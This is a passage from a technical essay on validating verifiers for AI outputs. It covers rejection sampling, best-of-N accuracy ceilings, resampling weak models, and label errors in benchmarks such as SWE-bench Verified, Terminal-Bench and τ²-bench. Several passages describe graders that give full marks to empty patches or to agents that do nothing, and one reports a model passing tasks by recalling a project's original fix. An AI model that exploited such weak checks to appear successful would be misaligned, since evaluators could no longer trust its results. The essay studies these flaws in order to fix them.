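The denominator is the chance that any one draw ends the search, so the average number of draws is

expected draws = 1 / (Tp + F(1 − p))

Dorner and colleagues derive both formulas, which assume independent draws and no limit on their number. The accuracy is easier to interpret as odds:

odds that an accepted candidate is correct = (T / F) × p / (1 − p)

The verifier multiplies the generator's odds by T/F. A verifier might have two possible thresholds, a lenient one with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, like the verifier in the table of 1,000 candidates, and a strict one with T = 0.5 and F = 0.02.

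| Base accuracy | Threshold | T/F | Accuracy | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Lenient | 9 | 79% | 2.9 |
| 0.30 | Strict | 25 | 91% | 6.1 |
| 0.05 | Lenient | 9 | 32% | 7.1 |
| 0.05 | Strict | 25 | 57% | 22.7 |

On the harder task, a verifier with the strict threshold needs nearly 23 draws, and the output it chooses is still wrong 43% of the time. For that output to be correct 90% of the time, the verifier would need a T/F of 171, for example by accepting half of the correct candidates and only 0.3% of the wrong ones.

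Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, find the same expected cost by a different method. They express the shortfall in accuracy using Youden's index, T − F, which is the rescaled balanced accuracy that Yin and colleagues use as a headline score. A higher index means higher accuracy if the verifier accepts the same share of candidates. Like balanced accuracy, the index can mislead when used to compare thresholds, because the strict threshold has the lower index but the higher accuracy.

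### The ceiling

A developer with compute to spare might try an even stricter threshold. Whether this helps depends on the shape of the ROC curve between the origin and the strict threshold. If that part is a straight line, T/F is 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 at every threshold on it. A threshold with T = 0.1 and F = 0.004 then takes about 30 draws on the easier task, and the chosen output is still correct 91% of the time. With such a curve, accuracy can't exceed 91% on the easier task or 57% on the harder one.

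Dorner and colleagues prove the general result. If T′(0) is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, then accuracy under ever stricter thresholds approaches

T′(0) p / (T′(0) p + 1 − p)

The exception is a verifier that scores some correct candidates above every wrong one. Its curve starts above the origin, and a strict enough threshold gives perfect accuracy with a finite amount of compute.

Real curves can be nearly flat where a steep slope is needed. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested reward models on stored answers from Llama-3.1-8B to problems that it solved less than 30% of the time. The problems came from MATH-500 and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Bae set each reward model's threshold to accept about 1% of wrong answers. The last column below is calculated from the published shares of problems that ended with a correct or a wrong accepted answer.

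| Reward model | Problems (average base accuracy) | Correct answers accepted | T/F | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | MATH-500 (13%) | 15% | 15 | 70% |
| InternLM2 Reward 7B | MATH-500 (13%) | 2% | about 2 | 19% |
| ArmorRM | GPQA (12%) | 3% | about 3 | 24% |
| Qwen PRM | GPQA (12%) | 2% | about 2 | 13% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, three of these four thresholds also rejected nearly all the correct answers. On GPQA, the answers Qwen PRM accepted were barely more accurate than a random pick. The same model was useful on MATH-500. Loosening its threshold there to accept 5% of wrong answers raised the share of correct answers accepted to 54%, while accuracy fell only to 64%.

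### Best-of-N and the same curve

Best-of-N has no threshold, but Dorner and colleagues show that its accuracy also depends only on p and the ROC curve. It fails when a wrong candidate outscores the other N − 1. Describe a wrong candidate by F, the share of all wrong candidates that score above it. For a wrong candidate drawn at random, every value of F from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Another candidate scores below it with probability

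ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

and all the others do so with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Averaging over F, and counting each of the N candidates as a possible wrong winner, gives

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) N ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

With a perfect verifier, T(F) is always 1 and the formula reduces to pass@N. With N = 2, the gain over a single attempt is p(1 − p)(2·AUC − 1), where AUC is the area under the whole ROC curve. As N grows, ψ(F)^(N−1) shrinks towards zero everywhere except near F = 0, so only the strict end of the curve affects the result. In the limit, best-of-N reaches the same ceiling as rejection sampling.

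The table below applies the formula to the easier task, with p = 0.3. The ROC curve runs in straight lines from the origin through the strict and lenient thresholds to the top right corner.

| Candidates per task | Pass@N | Best-of-N | Rejection sampling with the same average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | 88% | 78% | 91% |
| 10 | 97% | 87% | 91% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 91% | 91% |

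Rejection sampling does better because it stops as soon as it accepts a candidate, which leaves more draws for runs that take longer to find an acceptable one. It can beat pass@3 with an average of three draws, since some runs take many more than three. Dorner and colleagues prove that it never does worse than best-of-N with the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. However, the developer has to choose a threshold and generate candidates one after another, and can't predict how many draws a run will take.

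The advantage can be much smaller in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used public tests as the verifier for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Its simulations, based on the measured rates, compared two strategies. One stopped at the first program that passed, and the other drew a fixed number of programs and picked at random among those that passed. Stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget and had about the same success rate. Using the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about 0.4 percentage points on average. There was little to gain because no model ever solved most of the problems and the tests seldom accepted wrong programs.

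### Why a few samples cannot predict many

Suppose a second verifier has the same ROC curve as the one above, except that its curve runs straight from the origin to the lenient threshold. With rejection sampling at p = 0.3, the chosen output is equally likely to be correct with either verifier up to an average of 2.9 draws. With more draws, that probability rises to 91% with the first verifier but stays at 79% with the second. Best-of-2 gives 47.5% with the first and 46.8% with the second, a difference too small for most tests to detect. Best-of-20 gives 91% and 79%.

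Dorner and colleagues prove the stronger result that, whatever accuracy a developer observes up to some budget short of the maximum, one verifier consistent with those results eventually reaches perfect accuracy and another falls to zero. The second verifier gives its highest scores to wrong candidates, so a larger number of candidates (N) eventually makes the choice worse. A concave ROC curve rules out this decline, but with rejection sampling, accuracy could still stop where it is or rise to 100%.

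Their experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers. For individual questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 1,000 answers, estimated each verifier's ROC curve and predicted the accuracy of both selection rules. The predictions were close to the simulated results. But the curves and the simulated results came from the same 1,000 answers, so this confirms the formulas without showing that a small labelled sample could have predicted the outcome. On one question, best-of-N gave almost the same accuracy with every verifier up to N = 3, after which the verifiers' results diverged. Across all of GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B worked equally well as verifiers with few samples, but there was a noticeable gap between them with more. The experiments used single answers to mathematics questions and included no agents.

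Iyengar's analysis explains why small trials make verifiers look better than they are. False positives lower the success rate by at most N times F, where N is the number of candidates the selector may draw, so they do little damage when N is small. With p = 0.3 and the strict threshold, false positives lower the success rate by 1.5 percentage points when N is 5 and by 8.5 points when N is 50.

### Choosing a threshold under a cap

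If the selector may draw at most N candidates and returns nothing when it accepts none, Iyengar's formula for its success rate is

success = (Tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = Tp + F(1 − p)

The first factor is the accuracy with no cap on the number of draws, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts any output. On the easier task with five draws, the lenient threshold succeeds 69% of the time and the strict one 54%, because the strict one often accepts nothing. The strict threshold becomes the better choice at eleven draws, and at twenty it succeeds 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the lenient one.

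Iyengar found the same effect in recorded runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. With one patch per issue, submitting only patches that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Choosing thresholds from a labelled pilot led to no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. The loss with one attempt occurs only if nothing is submitted after a rejection. A selector that submits the rejected patch anyway resolves the same share of issues as it would without a verifier.

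### When a weak model cannot catch up

The ceiling matters most to developers who hope to replace an expensive model with many attempts by a cheap one. Stroebl and colleagues tested this idea on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and took the reference labels from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off their decimals passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

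Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write fragile code that happens to pass. A simpler reason is that weaker models write more wrong programs, so a larger share of their passing programs is wrong even if each wrong program is no more likely to pass than one from a stronger model. Stroebl and colleagues call this share, which is one minus precision, the false positive rate.

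A wrong program from a weaker model was less likely to pass the tests than one from a stronger model. Iyengar re-analysed the same HumanEval data with the standard false positive rate and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, although this rate rises as models improve, while the share of passing programs that are wrong falls. Both findings can be true because weaker models write more wrong programs. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, then 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

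Stroebl and colleagues state the condition under which resampling cannot close the gap:

P(strong model correct on one attempt) > P(weak model correct, given that the verifier accepts)

The right-hand side of the inequality is the weak model's precision averaged over the tasks, which is the highest accuracy it can reach with that verifier. If this limit is 79%, a model that succeeds 85% of the time on its first attempt stays ahead however many candidates the weak model generates. On both benchmarks, several models had limits below GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy. The models tested are all from the generation of Code Llama, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, so the results don't show which of today's cheap models could catch up with which expensive ones. Developers can check the inequality for any pair of models, and a better verifier can reverse it by raising the weak model's precision.

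### When a wrong output does harm

So far, a wrong output has counted the same as no output. Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1, an unsuccessful search a value of 0, and each false positive a negative value. They then replayed the HumanEval samples in 1,000 random orders to find the best maximum number of attempts. When a false positive counted as −4, the best maximum was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in their main comparison, even with no penalty for making more attempts. When the penalty for false positives was large enough, making no attempts was best.

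Outputs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct because tasks differ in difficulty, even though each attempt on a given task is equally likely to be right. The verifier accepts something on most easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama is right on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and on 13% of attempts at hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is then correct with probability 84%, on the second 58% and on the third 42%.

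Another attempt is worthwhile only if the odds that an accepted program is correct exceed the harm of accepting an incorrect program divided by the benefit of accepting a correct one. If the harm equals the benefit, the selector should stop after two attempts, and if the harm is twice the benefit, after one. If the harm is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt isn't worthwhile, because its odds are only about five to one. If all tasks were of one kind, the odds would be the same for every attempt, so the right number of attempts would be either zero or unlimited.

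Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, with no clear reason for the difference. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. When human experts re-checked answers that a verifier had accepted, they found more wrong answers among problems that had needed many attempts. This is unsurprising, because if only one candidate in 50 passes a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong ones, about half of those that pass are wrong. A high number of attempts is therefore a useful warning that the chosen output may be wrong, and a selector can record it without extra work.

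### Whether false negatives are harmless

Stroebl and colleagues argue that false negatives are less of a problem than false positives, because one can generate more candidates until the verifier accepts a correct one. This is exactly right if the verifier never accepts a wrong candidate and its rejections are independent. Halving T, the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, then doubles the number of candidates needed on average and leaves accuracy at 100%.

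If F is above zero, false negatives also lower accuracy, because rejecting a correct output leads to another draw, and each extra draw is another chance to accept a wrong one. Halving T lowers accuracy as much as doubling F, since both halve T/F. In practice, false positives matter more because F is usually smaller than T, so a change of a few percentage points has a larger proportional effect on F. With T = 0.9, F = 0.1 and p = 0.3, accuracy is 79%. Lowering T by ten percentage points reduces it to 77%, while raising F by ten points reduces it to 66%.

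Bae's simulations show that, on hard problems, accepting wrong answers matters much more than rejecting correct ones. They compared two policies for distributing an average of 16 attempts per problem across a set of mathematics problems. One took the unsolved problems in turn, and the other favoured those that a related model had solved. With answers from Pythia-1.4B, a small model that is right only 1.3% of the time, the second policy solved 11.1 percentage points more problems when the verifier made no errors. The advantage was 12.1 points when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but only 0.6 points when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. These figures measure the benefit of a better policy rather than accuracy, but the cause is the same. At a 5% false positive rate, 100 attempts produce about five wrong acceptances and one correct one, and each wrong acceptance removes a problem from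 the search.

The argument for sampling again fails when rejections are not independent. A true positive rate of 0.9 could mean that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct candidates on every task, or that it accepts all of them on nine tasks in ten and none on the tenth. If it never accepts a wrong candidate, sampling again eventually solves every task in the first case but never solves the tenth task in the second. If it accepts some wrong candidates on that tenth task, an unlimited search will eventually return one of them.

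Stroebl and colleagues say that a verifier might reject every correct solution, but that it is unclear whether this happens in practice. It does happen with verifiers that language models write. In the main tests by Yin and colleagues, verifier programs that rejected every candidate for their task accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections.

### Asking the verifier again

Another response to errors is to use the extra compute for verification, for example by asking several judges about each candidate and taking a majority vote. This raises the ceiling only if it raises T/F. A vote that accepts more correct candidates can still lower the ceiling if it increases acceptances of wrong ones by a larger factor.

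Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges, drawing a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. T/F fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, and the success rate hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly confirmed mistakes the judges shared. On GPQA, nine calls cut acceptances of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptances of correct ones by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

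### Measuring errors where selection happens

Even if a verifier's average error rates are accurate, they can give the wrong ceiling on the accuracy of the chosen output when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose base accuracy is 0.55 on half of the tasks and 0.05 on the other half, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones on every task (T = 0.9, F = 0.1). Rejection sampling is then right 92% of the time on the easier half and 32% on the harder half, for an overall accuracy of 62%. Putting the average base accuracy of 0.3 into the formula gives 79%. A selector returns one output per task, so the hard tasks count as much as the easy ones, even though they contribute few of the candidates that the verifier accepts in a pooled test.

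On GPQA, Iyengar found that the judges' true and false positive rates both varied with question difficulty. A forecast using rates pooled across questions put the gain from nine judge calls with 64 candidates at 10.0 percentage points, but the actual gain was 4.8. A forecast using each question's own rates gave 4.6.

Pooling can also make a ranker look better. The patch verifier in Iyengar's SWE-bench data tended to score patches for easy issues higher. This helps it separate correct from wrong patches across the whole test set, but not among patches for the same issue, which are the only ones a selector compares. The area under its ROC curve was 0.79 for the pooled patches and 0.75 within issues.

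A tester should therefore group tasks by base accuracy and measure T and F within each group, at the threshold the selector will use. These rates may not hold for another generator, as the HumanEval results show. For best-of-N, the relevant errors are roughly those among the highest-scoring 1/N of candidates, because the winner usually comes from there. With N = 16 and the example curve at p = 0.3, the top sixteenth contains fewer than 1% of the wrong candidates. A test set with 100 wrong candidates would have about one there, far too few to estimate the slope that sets the ceiling. Running best-of-16 and labelling the winners avoids estimating the slope, but each label then requires sixteen attempts.

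## Where the correct labels come from, and how they are checked

A verifier's measured error rate counts its disagreements with the reference labels, so mistakes in the labels distort it. Take the earlier table of 1,000 candidates, 300 of them correct, and suppose that 5% of the correct candidates and 5% of the wrong ones are mislabelled. Then 15 correct candidates are labelled wrong and 35 wrong ones are labelled correct. A perfect verifier would reject 35 of the 320 candidates labelled correct (11%) and accept 15 of the 680 labelled wrong (2%), and all 50 decisions would be counted as errors. Mislabelling can also hide a verifier's errors, since one that made exactly the same mistakes as the labels would seem perfect while accepting 35 wrong candidates.

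Labels can come from people, from a benchmark's official tests, or from the way somebody constructed the candidates. People can judge whether an output does what the user wanted, but they overlook faults and differ in their standards. Official tests apply one standard to every candidate, along with any mistakes in it. Construction gives a label without anyone judging the output. For example, a booking run with the booking step removed ought to be wrong. But this method covers only the candidates somebody thought to build.

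### Human labels

Rosset and colleagues released the labelled runs from their tests of the Universal Verifier as CUAVerifierBench. Each run has separate human labels for the two things the verifier reports, process and outcome. At least two annotators from Browserbase judged each of the 106 runs in the second set, after practising on ten runs with known answers. They disagreed about the outcome in 22 runs and about the process in 29. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for process, which leaves more room for opinion.

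The annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict. They then saw the verdict and its reasoning, and changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly all from success to failure. One annotator had judged a run successful because the agent had set a filter for weekly house cleaning, but the cleaner it recommended came from another source, and nothing showed that this cleaner offered weekly visits. The verifier rejected 62% of successful runs when measured against the first judgements, and 35% when measured against the revised ones. The false negative rate of 31% given earlier for this set is much closer to the second figure, so it probably relies on the revised labels. Some revisions were real corrections, as in the cleaning example, but others may have been deference to the verifier. New annotators who hadn't seen the verdicts could have shown which were which.

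The revision also shows how kappa can mislead. Disagreements about outcome fell from 22 runs to 18, yet kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The annotators judged fewer runs successful than before, which made agreement by chance more likely. Expected chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 0.52 to 0.64.

People agree more when the question is narrower. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected labels for 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a valuation model in a spreadsheet. Two practising bankers opened the agent's files and judged whether each of 2,464 criteria was met. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other judgements where necessary. The resulting dataset, BankerVerifierBench, takes half its runs from each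 of two models, so that the labels don't reflect only one agent's typical failures.

High agreement shows that annotators apply the instructions consistently, but it doesn't show that they are usually right unless their mistakes are independent. If each banker is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 7.9% then gives an e of about 4%, and both bankers would be wrong on only about four of the 2,464 criteria. But if both had learned the same mistaken accounting convention, they would agree whenever they applied it, and the calculation would leave out those errors. So it matters that the senior reviewer could also change labels on which the bankers agreed.

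High agreement among annotators didn't prevent errors in AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels. Its annotators agreed 89.3% of the time, but in the recheck mentioned earlier, an expert working with Rosset and colleagues found that 8 of 30 runs labelled successful were failures under the team's own guidelines. In one, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a mattress advertisement with a screenshot from a phone. That label was wrong, though the expert's verdicts on some of the other seven may reflect a stricter standard. Because only 30 runs were rechecked, the true share of failures among runs labelled successful could plausibly be from 14% to 44%. The expert rechecked no runs labelled as failures, so the recheck doesn't measure how many successes the annotators missed.

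Rosset and colleagues say that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, citing a kappa of 0.58 on outcome for the verifier and 0.57 between annotators. The comparison slightly favours the verifier, because its kappa is measured against the combined label of two or three people, which is less noisy than the individual labels used to measure agreement between annotators. A fairer test would compare the verifier and a further annotator with the same combined labels. Even then, equal agreement wouldn't mean that they were equally reliable for selection, because the verifier's mistakes could be mostly false positives and the person's mostly false negatives.

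Sometimes there is no good reason to use any one labeller as the reference. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an agent labelled software changes and two people audited its labels. The study took neither set of labels as the truth, so it reports kappa and other measures that treat both sets alike, and omits precision and recall. That is sensible for describing the data, but someone choosing among outputs needs to know which errors the verifier makes, and identifying those errors requires a reference set of labels.

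### Official tests

SWE-bench takes its tasks from issues that developers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. Its tests are the ones those developers wrote for their own fixes. An agent's fix must make some of these tests go from failing to passing and keep others passing. Because the tests were written for one particular fix, they can check for things the issue never mentions. In one task, the issue is that a function ignores one of its settings, but the test checks for a warning with the exact wording that the developers agreed on in a later discussion, which the agent can't see.

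For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI used the most severe rating, so a serious objection from one developer was enough to remove a task. The screening flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and removed 68.3% for that or another reason. OpenAI accepts that it probably removed some sound tasks. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the remaining tasks.

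The developers had to rate whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that would accept wrong solutions only in a free-text field for other problems. A year later, *UTBoost* (2025) generated additional tests to look for wrong solutions that the official tests accepted, and found that 26 of the 500 tasks had tests that were too weak. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed the official tests on those 26 tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. More tasks may be affected, since this method finds only the faults that its extra tests trigger.

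The screening had also missed many tests that were too strict. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that appears nowhere in the issue. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. These tasks were chosen because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

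Flawed tests also reward models that remember the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue doesn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. The tests would have labeled an equally good patch without that parameter "wrong". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set built in a similar way. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

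The replacement had the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. In one review of these, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. In another, engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the first reviewers to find that tests checked too little. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither shows how many broken tasks the filter missed.

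Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a patch is good enough to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches written by AI models. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes enter a project, and these four didn't know who had written each patch. After adjusting for noise in their decisions, METR found that they would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests. To measure the noise, METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68% of those.

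Maintainers turn down some acceptable patches, so METR divided the merge rate for AI patches by 0.68 to correct for this. The correction is right if maintainers turn down the same share of acceptable patches whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. Without it, the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was larger. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others were rejected for poor code quality. The result therefore means that passing the tests is a poor predictor of whether a maintainer will accept a patch, not that half of all passing patches are broken. Before validating a verifier, the tester has to decide whether it should judge if a patch works or if a maintainer would accept it.

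Much of the evidence on choosing among patches relies on the tests in SWE-bench Verified for labels. A selector that picks a valid patch the tests reject gets no credit, and the same errors affect the score of a "perfect" selector. Comparing two selectors on the same tasks is safer, because both are scored against the same faulty labels. Still, the gains of 1.7 points that Zou and colleagues reported for their step-level verifier are small compared with the 16% of tasks that have known flaws.

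Official checks for other agents have similar faults. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. In WebArena, 21.7% of the audited failures were acceptable runs that the answer matching had rejected. AssistantBench sends agents to live websites, and 5 of its 23 audited failures came from tasks that were broken, for example because a search engine no longer worked. But a wrong check doesn't always produce a wrong label. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, replacing the model judges' decisions with human ones changed the final result of only 8 of 200 attempts, because most of the other attempts with a judging error had already failed another check.

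### Verifier faults that look like agent failures

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) logged 28 defects in their own verifiers while building ReviveBench. In this benchmark, coding agents restore old software that no longer runs or rebuild engineering programs from public specifications. Of the 28 defects, 24 made a verifier reject correct work and two made one accept wrong work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

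The verifiers accepted the reference program, but that didn't show that an agent could pass by following the instructions. Liu and colleagues therefore solved every case by the method the specification prescribed and measured the remaining error. Four tolerances were tighter than that method could achieve.

Agreement among candidates exposed other defects. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another task, the reference program for a simulated industrial controller had a delay of one cycle. Checking the program against the expected answers could not reveal the error, because the program had generated those answers. The error was found only when three models produced identical logs that were one cycle early. But agreement does not prove that the reference is wrong. In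 a geometry task, four candidates agreed on a different area, and the reference was right. The program that generated the answers had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring it, and the grading program had not.

The 24 false negatives and two false positives don't show that verifiers are more often too strict than too lenient, because people investigate when a strong model fails an easy-looking task but not when a wrong output passes. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the source code of verifiers for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. They had one language model look for defects and a second try to refute each one. Of the 158 suspected defects that survived, 91 made the verifier too lenient and 29 made it too strict. By running actual candidates, they confirmed defects in 27 of the 82 tasks. One verifier checked a medical survival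 analysis by searching the script for five text patterns, and it passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.

### Labels known by construction

A tester can avoid judging outputs by starting from a solution known to be correct and making a change known to either keep it correct or make it wrong. Yin and colleagues built 4,993 test cases for their benchmark of verifiers this way and labelled each one before running any verifier on it. Removing a required action or altering an important value makes a candidate wrong, while changing the formatting or reaching the same result by another permitted route keeps it correct.

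Damaging a correct solution doesn't always make it wrong. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues made 133 candidates by cutting short the script that produces the reference solution or damaging one of its output files. The official tests accepted 44 of them. On inspection, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, in some cases because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The tests had wrongly accepted the other 10. On TB-Science, the official tests accepted 46 of 146 damaged candidates, and 41 of the 46 were still correct. If Zhang and colleagues had labelled every damaged candidate wrong, at least a quarter of those labels would have been mistaken on each benchmark, and a good verifier would have appeared to produce many false positives.

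### Six checks on labels and verifiers

Constructed labels and official verifiers can both be wrong, but usually for different reasons, so comparing them can expose errors in either. Yin and colleagues based a six-check audit, Verifier4Verifier, on this comparison. They applied it to 267 tasks, auditing both the official verifiers and the cases they had constructed.

| Check | What the auditor does | What it detects |
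|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the official verifier on every case and compares its verdict with the constructed label | Changes that did not have the intended effect, and bugs in the verifier |
| Repeatability | Runs it again on the same case from the same starting state | Verdicts that vary by chance |
| Provenance | Links each verdict to the exact case and version of the verifier that produced it | Verdicts left over from an older case or verifier |
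| Input-label consistency | Looks for cases in a task that give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels | Labels that no verifier could match, because the evidence doesn't distinguish the cases |
| Trivial baselines | Tries verifiers that accept everything, reject everything, or accept only the reference solution | Sets of cases without enough wrong candidates, correct candidates or valid variants |
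| Mutation | Changes one check in the official verifier and looks for a case whose verdict changes | Requirements that none of the cases test |

When a label and the official verdict disagreed, Yin and colleagues checked the task's requirements to decide which was wrong. They fixed faults in their own cases and removed 45 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, because of confirmed faults in the source material. In 35 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the labels were unreliable because a shared program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Another task asked for a program that removes scripts from web pages. Its test opened the cleaned page in a browser and looked for a pop-up alert, so if the browser failed to start, there was no alert and the candidate passed. The remaining task's test gave opposite verdicts on identical runs.

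Five more of the removed tasks came from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, where the answer key contradicted the rules about which arguments an agent may leave out. The other three came from SWE-bench, where the scoring program misread some test output and gave full marks when the report contained no tests, so a patch that did nothing could pass.

The remaining 222 tasks passed all six checks. Their official verdicts match the constructed labels on all 4,993 cases, and the cases exposed all 1,410 deliberate changes to the verifiers. Yin and colleagues kept only the tasks with full agreement, which makes the agreement less impressive. They also point out that it doesn't guarantee that every label is correct. All six checks can pass if the person who built a case misread the task in the same way as the person who wrote the verifier.

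Zhang and colleagues used a similar procedure to decide which official verdicts could serve as labels in their tests of Veritas. The official verifier had to accept the reference solution, accept some candidates and reject others, and give the same verdicts in three runs. Deleting any one of its checks also had to change the verdict on at least one candidate, and a person had to resolve every case where a verdict differed from the intended label. On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, they left out the repeated runs and the deletion test. The two papers share three authors, so the similarity isn't independent support for their methods.

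Only 89 of 146 τ²-bench tasks met these requirements. In 24 of the others, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and on 23 of those the official verifier gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. The requirements also removed 33 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks because the reference solution failed, gave no verdict or could not run in the test environment. An error rate measured on the remaining tasks applies to tasks that are easy to run and have working checks, which may differ from the tasks a user cares about.

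How far a certified label can be trusted also depends on which candidates the auditor tried. On SWE-bench Verified, 138 of 140 tasks passed Zhang and colleagues' requirements, although OpenAI had found many tests in that benchmark that reject valid patches. The candidates for each task were the reference patch, an empty patch and, where possible, the reference patch with one of its added lines removed. None was a different but valid fix, so an overly strict test could pass every requirement. Zhang and colleagues call certification necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy label.

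### Who checks the checks?

If labels need checking, so does whatever checks them, and it isn't obvious when the checking can stop. In SWE-bench, for example, each new audit found faults that the earlier ones had missed.

Additional checks don't help if they share the original mistake. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), which audits benchmarks where a written policy determines the right decision, describes errors shared by the process that generates the reference answers and the replay meant to confirm them. Asking more language models only partly solves this, since the nine judges Kohli tested were worth about two independent votes.

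The best reply to the objection is that a fallible check is still useful if it fails for different reasons from the thing it checks, because an error in either one then shows up as a disagreement. The SWE-bench audits found different faults because they used different evidence. Developers read the tests, *UTBoost* ran new ones, and OpenAI started from tasks that a model kept failing. A person can settle each disagreement by going back to the task's requirements, as Yin and colleagues did.

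Building test cases with known answers can also end the regress of judges checking other judges, because the person who planted a fault knows it is there. Zhang and colleagues tested their language-model auditor on one verifier written to be correct and another with a planted defect. The auditor reported nothing on the first and found the defect in the second. Two cases are far too few to estimate its error rate, but the expected answers didn't depend on another judge's opinion. Someone still has to confirm that the "correct" version is correct and that the planted change matters. The damaged Terminal-Bench candidates show that this is easy to get wrong.

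Independent checks expose some label errors but not all, and those that remain are mostly errors on which all the sources agree. This is a problem when a tester reviews only the cases where the verifier and the label disagree. Each review either keeps the label or changes it to match the verifier, so measured accuracy can rise but never fall, and mistakes shared by the verifier and the label are never reviewed. To find those mistakes, the tester also has to send a random sample of the cases where the two agree for review, preferably to someone who hasn't seen either verdict.

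## Showing that a verifier catches the failures it targets

Overall error rates can hide a failure that a verifier never catches. If 2% of a support agent's wrong candidates issue a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, a verifier could accept all of them and still reject 98% of wrong candidates. A tester has to give the verifier examples of this specific failure to find out whether it catches them.

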